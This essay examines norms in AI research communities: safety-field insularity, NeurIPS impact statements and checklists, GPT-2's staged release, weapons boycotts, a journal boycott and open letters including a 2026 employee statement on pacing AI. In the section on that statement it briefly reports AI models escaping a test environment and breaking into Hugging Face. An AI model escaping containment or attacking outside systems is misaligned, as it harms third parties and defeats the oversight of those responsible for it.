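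*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes Ahmed and colleagues as finding that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture. In response, it proposes a code of conduct that would turn informal habits, such as posting ideas on forums, into a duty to share research materials publicly.

Ahmed is a critic of the community she studies. The notes to a podcast interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, describe AI safety as a field that sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency. Her being a critic doesn't make her observations wrong, but a more serious limitation is that she and her colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so they can't show that safety researchers are unusually insular. Roytburg and Miller's figures for collaboration within each side, 73.5% for safety and 68.2%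 for ethics, suggest that safety may be only slightly more insular than ethics.

The paper drew only three comments when someone posted it on LessWrong, a forum that many safety researchers use. One reader found the introduction hard to follow and couldn't identify the main point, the person who shared the link explained that it wasn't their paper, and the third comment was about formatting. The other readers may have agreed, disagreed or stopped at the abstract.

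Several people in and around AI safety told a journalist for Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the community does keep to itself, but they gave practical reasons. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is too slow for such a fast-changing field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it is much easier to work with someone you already know than to vet a stranger. The AI researcher David Krueger had asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish at ordinary machine-learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

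These explanations are reasonable, but they don't answer the worry about monoculture, because people who save time by working only with friends will hear fewer objections, whatever their motives. A reader who runs an AI safety programme commented under the Transformer article that the field does emphasise fast progress too much.

Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, but it accepts only a small share of them. A small circle of like-minded donors pays for much of the training in the field. The largest, Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $205 million on work related to advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the magazine was criticising a community it belongs to. The AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have earned the trust of existing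 members, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough to get in. Applicants therefore have good reason to learn what the mentors, donors and moderators approve of. Someone could test whether the programmes also change what people believe by surveying applicants beforehand and comparing those who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed.

### Who posts, and who keeps quiet

People praise and scold each other publicly in online arguments, which can reveal their norms. But only a minority of researchers take part, so those norms may not be shared across the field. In the NLP metasurvey, for example, 18% of respondents routinely posted on Twitter.

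Even the 18% who post don't contribute equally. Suppose that in a group of 100 researchers, three write 50 posts a month each, 15 write two each, and the rest write none. The three then write 150 of the 180 posts, or 83%, so software that measured the mood of the discussion would mostly measure the mood of three people. A larger sample of posts wouldn't help, because it would contain the same imbalance.

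A sound study would start with a list of researchers, such as those who published at a particular conference, and check which of them have social media accounts. It would count each person once, however often they post, and compare their public statements with their answers to an anonymous survey. The survey would also show whether people who post hold different views from those who only read.

Impressions formed online can affect behaviour even when they are wrong. A doctoral student who sees colleagues mock a paper about extinction may decide not to write one, even if only three people mocked it.

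Researchers at companies have another reason to keep quiet. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there scrutinized papers and blog posts, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned how the work would look, not whether it was sound. He said this affected which projects people took on, since nobody wants to spend months on something they may not be allowed to publish. He also said the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

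He is a single anonymous source. But if he is right, we can't conclude from a small number of OpenAI papers on a particular danger that its researchers didn't care about it. The problem may have grown as companies have come to do more of the research. Among the papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, the share with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. One way to check would be to follow researchers who leave such companies and see whether they start to publish on subjects they had avoided.

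## Attempts to set norms for AI research

Between 2018 and 2020, people in AI tried to establish new rules about discussing harm in papers, releasing powerful models and working on weapons. They also defended the old rule that papers should be free to read. Unlike questionnaires, these cases can show whether people act on their opinions when deadlines, employers and money are involved.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

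In March 2018 the computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues called on referees to make authors discuss the harm their research could do. NeurIPS adopted a version of this idea in 2020, requiring every paper to include a section on the work's broader impact on society, both good and bad. The section didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it did not apply to their work.

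Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest were just "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words. About 10% of papers opted out, though the figure ranges from 7% if none of the ambiguous statements are counted as opting out to 11% if all of them are.

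| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |
| All papers | 10% | 169 |

Three-quarters of the theory papers included some kind of statement, although the organisers had told theorists they didn't need to write one. Those who included one must have thought it worthwhile, or thought that other people expected it.

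The requirement quickly changed what authors wrote. Birhane and colleagues studied 100 highly cited papers, the most recent from 2019, and only two mentioned possible harm. In 2020, 80% of the statements contained "negative" or a synonym. These figures measure different things, and a word count doesn't measure how hard anyone thought about harm. But opinion in the field can't have shifted enough in a year to explain such a large difference.

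Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed researchers about the new requirement to write broader impact statements. Ashurst and colleagues report that the vast majority of the authors surveyed had spent less than two hours on their statements, and just under half had spent less than one. Sixteen percent of respondents had sought outside help. Some supporters of the requirement said that thinking about the question was the most valuable part.

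Authors also wrote more about benefits than about harm. Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements and found that some authors left out negative consequences or denied there were any. The most common concerns were bias (24%), reliability (21%) and privacy (19%), while only 6% of the statements discussed effects on jobs and workers.

Ashurst and colleagues blame the incentives, because authors had to write a statement but nobody required it to be good. A NeurIPS official told VentureBeat (*NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*) that referees would judge papers on their technical contribution alone, and that ethics specialists would check any papers that raised concerns. Of the more than 9,400 submissions that year, 13 went to ethics review, and the organisers rejected four of those on ethical grounds. Most authors therefore had little reason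 to write a thoughtful statement.

Some researchers attacked the requirement on social media, and it lasted only a year. The 2021 programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, replaced the section with a checklist about responsible research, which asked whether authors had discussed possible negative effects on society. They explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (2021) that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. Authors could answer "no" to some questions without risking rejection. Any discussion of harm now had to fit within the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine. They encouraged authors to use the extra page to discuss harm, but authors could use it for another experiment instead.

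The checklist also included questions about the treatment of people who take part in research. In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) examined NeurIPS papers that used online workers to label, evaluate or write data. They found 37 such papers in 2019, 34 in 2020 and 48 in 2021.

| What the papers disclosed | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Did the 2021 checklist ask for it? |
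|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay | 11% | 12% | 54% | Yes |
| Review by an ethics board | 0% | 18% | 19% | Yes, if applicable |
| Workers' consent | 3% | 9% | 17% | No |
| Workers' demographics | 11% | 12% | 10% | No |

The rise in disclosures of pay is far too large to be due to chance, even with so few papers. Authors disclosed demographics no more often than before, so they hadn't become more open about everything, and the question about pay probably caused most of the rise. The question about ethics boards made almost no difference, perhaps because authors can look up what they paid just before the deadline but can't get approval for a study they have already finished. It is also often unclear whether people who label data count as research subjects under American rules.

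Disclosing pay doesn't make it fair, and nearly half of the authors didn't disclose it even when asked directly. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that psychologists who used online workers disclosed such details far more often. Ethics boards have overseen psychology for decades, so psychologists had an older habit of disclosing them.

The 2026 NeurIPS handbook still requires the checklist but not a separate section on broader impact. Organisers reject papers without a checklist before review, according to NeurIPS guidelines. Authors should still consider possible harm and may discuss it anywhere in the paper.

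Some authors answer very briefly. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical methods, answers "No" to the question about impacts and explains that it mentions a benefit but does not address any harm. The justification in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) only describes the paper as "a deep benchmark analysis". Two papers are too few to show how common such answers are, and neither topic is obviously dangerous, but these examples show that an author can complete the form without discussing harm.

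Similar requirements spread to ICML and to leading conferences on computer vision and language processing, as *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) describes. The requirements have lasted, but this doesn't show that researchers now expect one another to think about harm. One test would be whether authors write about harm when no conference requires it.

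### GPT-2 and restraint in publication

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. The company described how the model worked but released only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It presented this decision as an experiment that might encourage other laboratories to think about when to hold back their work. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

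Many academics objected. Some thought the danger was exaggerated and that OpenAI wanted publicity. Others complained that they couldn't check claims about a model they couldn't use. They also argued that secrecy would do little to stop governments or rich companies, which could build their own version, but would hold back university researchers who wanted to study the risks.

OpenAI could not make anyone else comply. In August 2019 two recent Brown University graduates released their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing power. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also planned to release a version but changed his mind after talking to other people, including OpenAI employees. He said he wanted to support a norm of caution, though he doubted that this model was very dangerous. His decision is a rare documented case of someone in AI giving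 up a planned release because of an argument about norms, but it made no practical difference because the Brown graduates released their version anyway.

A norm against releasing a dangerous model only works if nearly everyone who can build the model follows it, whereas a journal boycott can succeed even if a few hundred researchers ignore it. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model after a delay, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could be because the model was never very dangerous or because the delay gave people time to prepare, and a single release isn't enough to tell which.

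The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, then tried to develop practices for the whole field. Its *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) recommends that researchers report what their work contributes, how it could cause harm and how much computing power they used. It also recommends that research leaders look for risks earlier and praise staff who find them. It recommends that conferences consider possible harm in peer review and set up a separate process for judging risky papers.

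The recommendations were voluntary, and the Partnership on AI admitted that researchers had not reached a consensus. At its meetings, some said that the consequences of their work were not their concern, while others felt responsible but didn't know what to do. The organisation pointed out that biosecurity and computer security already had procedures for publishing dangerous findings, while AI's rapid progress had given its researchers less time to develop them. In computer security, people who find a flaw in a program usually tell the manufacturer first, so that it can fix the flaw before they publish, but there is no equivalent fix for a language model that writes convincing spam.

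Frontier labs now keep much more secret than OpenAI did in 2019, and not only for safety. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, hardware, computing power and training method. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons. It sold access to GPT-4 but withheld the design, which a competitor would want, whereas in 2019 it had explained GPT-2's design and withheld the model, which a spammer would want.

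Keeping designs secret could improve safety, since publishing them might help less careful companies catch up. But any company could use this argument to justify protecting its trade secrets. Secrecy is more likely to be about safety if the company shares the details with outside safety testers, who don't compete with it, and also holds back products that would make money. A company that withholds only what its rivals could use is probably protecting its business.

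AI developers are still cautious about releases in some ways. Frontier labs routinely test new models for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. Before OpenAI released two models for anyone to download in August 2025, its researchers trained one to be as capable as they could make it at biological and computer attacks, to see how much harm a malicious user could do. NeurIPS also advises authors in its handbook to release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as conditions that users must accept.

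Most researchers in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues favoured reviewing risky work before publication. OpenAI's critics may therefore have objected less to caution in general than to one company deciding for itself what was dangerous.

### Refusing weapons work

In February 2018 KAIST, a leading science university in South Korea, opened a centre for military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, organised a boycott in response. More than 50 researchers from about 30 countries said they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave this assurance, and the researchers ended the boycott within days of announcing it.

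It is hard to say whether the boycott changed anything at KAIST. The centre stayed open, and Shin said the university had never intended to build such weapons. Walsh and the others could not inspect its work. They did get KAIST's president to make a public commitment, which would embarrass the university if it broke its word. The boycotters risked very little, because few of them depended on KAIST for jobs or money.

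In a 2022 interview with Stanford HAI, *Rob Reich*, the philosopher Rob Reich complained that AI lacked biology's professional penalties. After a scientist used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on human embryos, his colleagues ostracised him and no journal would publish his work. The Chinese government eventually imprisoned him. Reich said that almost nobody could name an AI scientist ostracised by colleagues over a model. The KAIST boycott shows that AI researchers can threaten to ostracise an institution, at least when they sacrifice little by making the threat and the institution can satisfy them with a promise.

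Later in 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangerous technologies, published a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 2,400 people signed it, including Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind. The pledge had no enforcement, and most signatories probably gave up no work they wanted to do. But other researchers could see from the signatures how many colleagues disapproved of such weapons.

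In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter protesting against Project Maven, a contract to help the US Defense Department analyse video from drones. They told the company to stay out of "the business of war", and about a dozen later resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but said it would continue to work with the military in other areas. The Defense Department continued Maven with other contractors.

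The employees won partly because skilled AI engineers were scarce and could easily find other jobs. But in April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. These protests included sit-ins at Google's offices, so the comparison isn't exact, but the dismissals probably changed what other employees expected to happen if they protested.

In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new principles. It argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. This did not necessarily break his own pledge, which covered only autonomous weapons. But Google had made its promise under pressure from its employees, and withdrew it less than seven years later even though doing so exposed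 the company to public criticism.

OpenAI also relaxed its rules. In January 2024 it removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, but still forbade customers to use its models to develop weapons. By the end of that year it had agreed to work with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, on defences against drones.

Anthropic already worked with the US military, but in February 2026 it refused to allow its models to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Defense Department responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk. So companies still refuse some military uses of AI, but they no longer object to military work as a whole.

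In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, far more researchers strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons than work on military logistics. The NeurIPS rule on weapons research is also narrow. The conference rejects research whose "primary goal" is to make weapons more lethal, but an author who develops a better method of tracking moving objects can still publish it, even if an army is likely to use it.

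### The journal boycott

The researchers who boycotted *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2018 were defending free access to papers, which was already common in their field. In 2001, 40 members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* had resigned to support a free alternative, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. By 2018 a young researcher could build a career without ever publishing behind a paywall, so those who signed the boycott statement could keep their promise without changing how they published.

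The boycott had no formal penalties either, but the list of signatories was public and the journal's papers carried their authors' names. Colleagues could therefore check whether signatories kept their word far more easily than Walsh could check what KAIST was building.

Despite the boycott, Springer Nature launched *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2019. The journal has attracted plenty of authors, and its papers are widely cited. But it has not become the field's outlet of record, which is the role Dietterich's statement opposed for a subscription journal. Researchers still present most of their important work at conferences whose papers are free to read, and in 2022 the organisation behind the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* started another free journal.

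AI researchers like conferences because they publish quickly, and might have ignored a slower journal like *Nature Machine Intelligence* even without a boycott. Counting how many of the roughly 3,000 signatories have published there since, and checking whether similar researchers who didn't sign have done so more often, would help show whether the boycott had an effect. The names of the signatories and of the journal's authors are public.

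### Why some norms lasted

| | Impact statements | GPT-2 | Weapons | Journal boycott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the rule | Conference organisers | A company | Academics and employees | Academics |
| What they asked for | A discussion of possible harm | Delay in releasing risky models | Refusal to work on weapons | Refusal to submit, review or edit |
| How they enforced it | Rejection of papers without the form | No enforcement | Boycotts, protests and resignations | Public list of names |
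| Who resisted | Some authors | Many academics | Military customers and some managers | The publisher |
| What happened | The separate section lasted a year, but the checklist remains | Full release after nine months, though testing before release continued | Quick promises, some of which companies later dropped | The journal survived, but most major outlets stayed free |

It seems to have helped when a proposed norm fit existing practice. Researchers who wanted free journals asked colleagues to keep doing what they already did, while OpenAI asked them to break Merton's norm of sharing. Whether a norm suits employers also matters. Companies still withhold the details of their models, long after the dispute over GPT-2, because secrecy also protects their profits.

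How much people must give up to follow a rule can change after they accept it. Google gave up one contract in 2018, but AI companies later had more military business to lose and governments that wanted their help. An employee who refuses an assignment may lose her job, which is a greater sacrifice than refusing to publish in one journal when many others are available. Campaigners should therefore consider what people will have to give up to keep a promise in five years, not only on the day they sign it.

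Colleagues also need to see who is following a rule. They can look up an author's publications, but they can't see what a company does under a secret contract or why it kept a model private. Conferences have recently made their checklists more visible. In 2021 authors could leave the NeurIPS checklist out of the published paper, but the organisers now require it in the final version. From 2025, the major conference EMNLP publishes authors' answers to a similar checklist, according to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*. The organisers expect this to make authors more careful, but younger researchers may see hundreds of one-line answers and wrongly conclude that nobody takes the questions seriously.

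Enforcement has kept the NeurIPS checklist in use because organisers can easily reject a paper if the form is missing. Deciding whether an author has thought hard enough about misuse is harder to enforce, since it takes time and expertise. NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds under its 2021 ethics review process, according to its own retrospective. The journal boycott had no formal enforcement, so a rule that already suits most people may not need any.

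Four cases can suggest these causes but can't establish them, partly because all four are well-known disputes. A fair sample would include proposals that failed at once and were forgotten. The possible causes also overlap. The journal boycott fitted existing practice, was easy for most people to join and was easy to check, so we can't tell which of these advantages mattered most. Comparing the checklist's questions about pay and ethics boards gives better evidence, because the same conference put both to the same authors in the same year, with the same penalties.

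## Open letters and public pledges

The researchers who boycotted *Nature Machine Intelligence* made a promise about their own conduct. In most open letters about AI, the signers ask somebody else to act, so signing requires less of them. A researcher who signs still states a belief, shows readers that one more person agrees, and makes a commitment. But a signer may not believe every sentence, readers may misjudge what the signers agree on, and the commitment may be too vague to break.

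### Four letters about AI

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which later organised the weapons pledge, published a letter recommending more research on making AI "robust and beneficial". Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio and LeCun signed it, as did Dietterich, three years before his journal boycott. The letter came with a list of research topics, and Elon Musk, another signatory, gave the Institute $10 million for grants, so researchers who agreed with the letter could apply for money to act on it.

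The Institute's next famous letter, in March 2023, was much more demanding. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and the letter called on all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence saying the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The fourth letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from employees of the AI companies in July 2026.

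| Letter | What it asked for | Who would have to act | Some of the signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | More research on beneficial AI | Researchers and funders | Hassabis, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Musk |
| March 2023 | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI labs, or governments if the labs refused | Bengio, Russell, Musk |
| May 2023 | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction | Nobody in particular | Hinton, Bengio, Hassabis, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei |
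| July 2026 | An international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development | The US government | Amodei, John Schulman, Jakub Pachocki |

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who run OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed the one-sentence statement but not the letter that asked their companies to stop training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about dangerous AI from them. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, but it also suited Anthropic, which wanted to keep training.

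### Why people signed the pause letter

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the pause letter why they had signed. They emailed 143 people, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. They wrote the study for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It was not peer reviewed, but the interviewees read and approved the passages about them.

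Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought it made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Most did not expect the catastrophe that parts of the letter warned about. They worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and people becoming attached to chatbots.

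The signatories wanted the letter to draw attention. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, hoped it would reach regulators and thought that a thousand signatures would make no difference by themselves. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter made it easier for companies to justify being cautious. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan doubted that companies would pause, partly because they didn't trust their competitors to pause too. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a letter, but that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

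Only about a quarter of the people contacted took part, and Struckman and Kupiec made a special effort to reach signatories at MIT. They carried out most of the interviews in April and May, when no lab had announced a pause, and people find it easy to say they never expected something once it has failed to happen. Some signatories did want a pause. James Koppel, a software researcher, did not think it was safe to develop anything more powerful than GPT-4.

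Still, the study shows how an open letter can make readers overestimate how many people share a view, because each name appears under the whole text whatever the signer thought of it. Readers who saw the names probably concluded that all these experts wanted labs to stop training for six months, but many of them only wanted a public debate about AI.

### The employees' statement of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from the fact that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The statement warns that if they succeed, AI may improve faster than people can understand or control it, and society may need to buy time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. The statement therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

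The letter does not ask anyone to slow down now, as Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Some journalists missed this. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, opens with the claim that the employees urged the government to slow development. CNN's readers were therefore told that a thousand people had made a stronger demand than the one they signed.

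Stan counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day of the launch, and the list later grew to 1,386. Besides Amodei, the signatories included several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI (Pachocki) and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

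Many signatories added comments, which show that some of them agree on little. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow down to survive. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive.

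Schulman, a founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge matters when, for example, two companies would each slow down if the other did. Each could learn from an anonymous survey that the other is willing, but might still wonder whether the other had seen the survey and believed it. A public list of names removes some of that doubt, because each company knows the other has read it. Some doubt remains because the employees who signed don't necessarily decide what their companies do.

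### Did the statement reveal hidden agreement?

The number of people who signed surprised some readers. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, calls the statement strong evidence that support for preventing a catastrophe is greater than people thought. It also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts the effects of AI, as revising his probabilities largely because of the news.

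But they don't work at the labs. For this to be a case of pluralistic ignorance, most lab employees must have already held the view and thought their colleagues didn't. No published survey seems to have measured either belief before the launch. A lab researcher had already told Field and colleagues in 2025 that his company's leaders encouraged such discussions, so the agreement may have been invisible only to outsiders.

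Some people may also have changed their minds just before signing. In the week before the launch, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. An OpenAI employee who signed wrote that recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources than people had thought. Mowshowitz said the attack had changed his opinion about whether labs should slow down. If the organisers recorded when each person signed, they could count how many signed before the disclosure. Those people can't have been responding to the news, although some OpenAI staff may have known about the attack earlier.

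Anthropic employees who signed were also agreeing with their chief executive, which takes no courage. Some may have signed mainly to please their managers, which would be preference falsification. Or approval from the top may have encouraged people to express a worry they had hidden for fear of punishment. Either explanation would account for a long list of names. An anonymous survey of the same employees could help tell which is right, because those who had signed to please management would be less supportive when nobody could identify them.

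The request was also very mild. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed without knowing whether slowing down would ever be necessary. When AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the pace of progress in 2024, as many preferred faster progress as slower. People in both groups could have signed this statement without contradicting themselves, because even someone who wants faster progress can support having the ability to slow it down. So the signatures don't show how many employees secretly wanted a slowdown.

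The petition circulated inside the companies before it was public. Bloomberg, which broke the story, reported more than 1,100 names, according to Engadget's *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, so the organisers had probably collected most of them before the story ran. People who receive a petition from a colleague can ask who else has signed, so the signatures are not all independent judgments.

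The mild wording and senior people's support seem enough to explain how many people signed. Some agreement may also have been previously hidden, especially between companies, whose employees have fewer chances to learn what their rivals think. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that he was glad to see a consensus across labs.

### What a count of names leaves out

A total of 1,134 signatories means little unless we know how many people could have signed. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask compared the number of signatories with each company's employee count on LinkedIn, and thezvi reproduces his figures.

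| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These figures are rough because Trask counted signatories by searching the website for each company's name. The LinkedIn totals presumably include salespeople, lawyers and others who do no research. If only a third of Anthropic's employees did technical work, and all of its signatories came from that third, the share would be 29% instead of 9.8%. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, so many junior employees may never have been invited.

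We also can't treat the other 96% of employees as opponents. They may have disagreed, been afraid to sign, never seen the text or thought it too weak. The table doesn't show that people at Anthropic worry about AI five times as much as people at Google, either. Anthropic attracts people who are already worried, and it endorsed the statement, while Google didn't immediately reply to CNN's request for comment.

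We can't detect a threshold effect from the total either. The 1,134 signers could each have been willing to sign alone, or each could have waited for one more name than the person before, like the rioters in Granovetter's example. In Granovetter's model, the process stops at a share r where F(r) = r, and F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is at most r. Knowing r would therefore give us only one point on the curve, which many different distributions of thresholds would fit. We don't know r here, because we don't know how many people could have signed.

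The order of signing could help show whether earlier signatures influence later signers, but a burst of names can have other causes. If 300 people sign soon after a famous scientist does, they may have followed her, or the organisers may have just emailed a new department. To tell the difference, we would need to know when each person was invited and how many names they could see. Organisers could also test for influence by showing the current total to a random half of the people they invite. If that half signed more often, the earlier signatures would have influenced them.

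Publication does not seem to have set off a large cascade of signatures. At most 252 of the 1,386 people on the later list, or 18%, signed after the first day. The organisers may already have reached most of the people who were willing to sign.

In 2023 pranksters added false signatures to the pause letter, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Struckman and Kupiec put the total number of signatures at more than 50,000 within two months. The Institute's list has a little over 30,000, probably because the Institute left out names it couldn't verify.

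### The critics

Critics of the pause letter thought it drew attention to the wrong dangers. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, said it focused on science-fiction risks and ignored the harm AI was already doing. The 2026 statement met different objections. Engadget said it came too late, after companies had invested billions of dollars in an arms race. Engadget also doubted that a government with a haphazard approach to AI and little interest in international cooperation would act.

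Nate Soares complained that the statement played down the danger. The phrase "emerging risks", for example, could mean either models that break into other companies' computers or machines that wipe out humanity. He also objected to the mention of security measures, because he doesn't think they could contain an AI that keeps making itself more intelligent. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous, but defended it on the grounds that a clearer statement would have drawn fewer signatures. He is probably right about that, but the more ways a statement can be read, the less we can infer from each signature about what the signer believes.

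David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, attacked Amodei and Altman in September, after both had called for pacing frontier AI development. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), an article on the conservative website Townhall, quotes his post at length. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI lead the field by a wide margin and can slow down whenever they like. He said their wish for government involvement looks like an attempt to get rules that would hold back their competitors.

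The employees answered that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. This is less convincing if only two companies are at the front, because each needs to trust only the other. However, competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law, which is why Amodei says that some kinds of coordination need the government's help. The fact that the companies keep going doesn't settle the dispute, because a company that sincerely wants to slow down together with its rivals would keep going for now, and so would one that only wants to look responsible. The two kinds of company would behave differently if the government allowed them to coordinate.

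### Do the pledges bind anyone?

Musk announced a new AI company, xAI, less than four months after signing the letter that called for a six-month pause. Its first model was weaker than GPT-4, so he did not break the letter's terms, but he still joined the race that he and the other signers had criticized.

A company's own written promises should bind it more tightly than an open letter does. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic revised the policy openly, which is better than secretly breaking it. But if a company can rewrite a promise when keeping it puts it at a disadvantage, its rivals have little reason to make the same promise.

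Amodei signed *Pacing the Frontier* five months later, which was consistent with the new policy. His company had said that it wouldn't necessarily stop on its own, and he was now asking for a way to coordinate a stop with others. The companies' endorsements of the statement committed them to very little. OpenAI said that the world may need to pace AI at some point and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

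Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had sped up its own development since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misaligned AI agents could do. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that its employees have.
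2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which would let outsiders check whether a company was keeping its promises, including any later promise to slow down. Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk posted "Dario is right", but later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new abilities from the public. Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

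Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't. He also notes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. In his longer article, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he grants that Amodei may be sincere but asks whether the industry should be left to police itself. Evaluators do have some power, since a damaging report could frighten customers and investors, but that power depends on what the company lets the evaluators see and publish.

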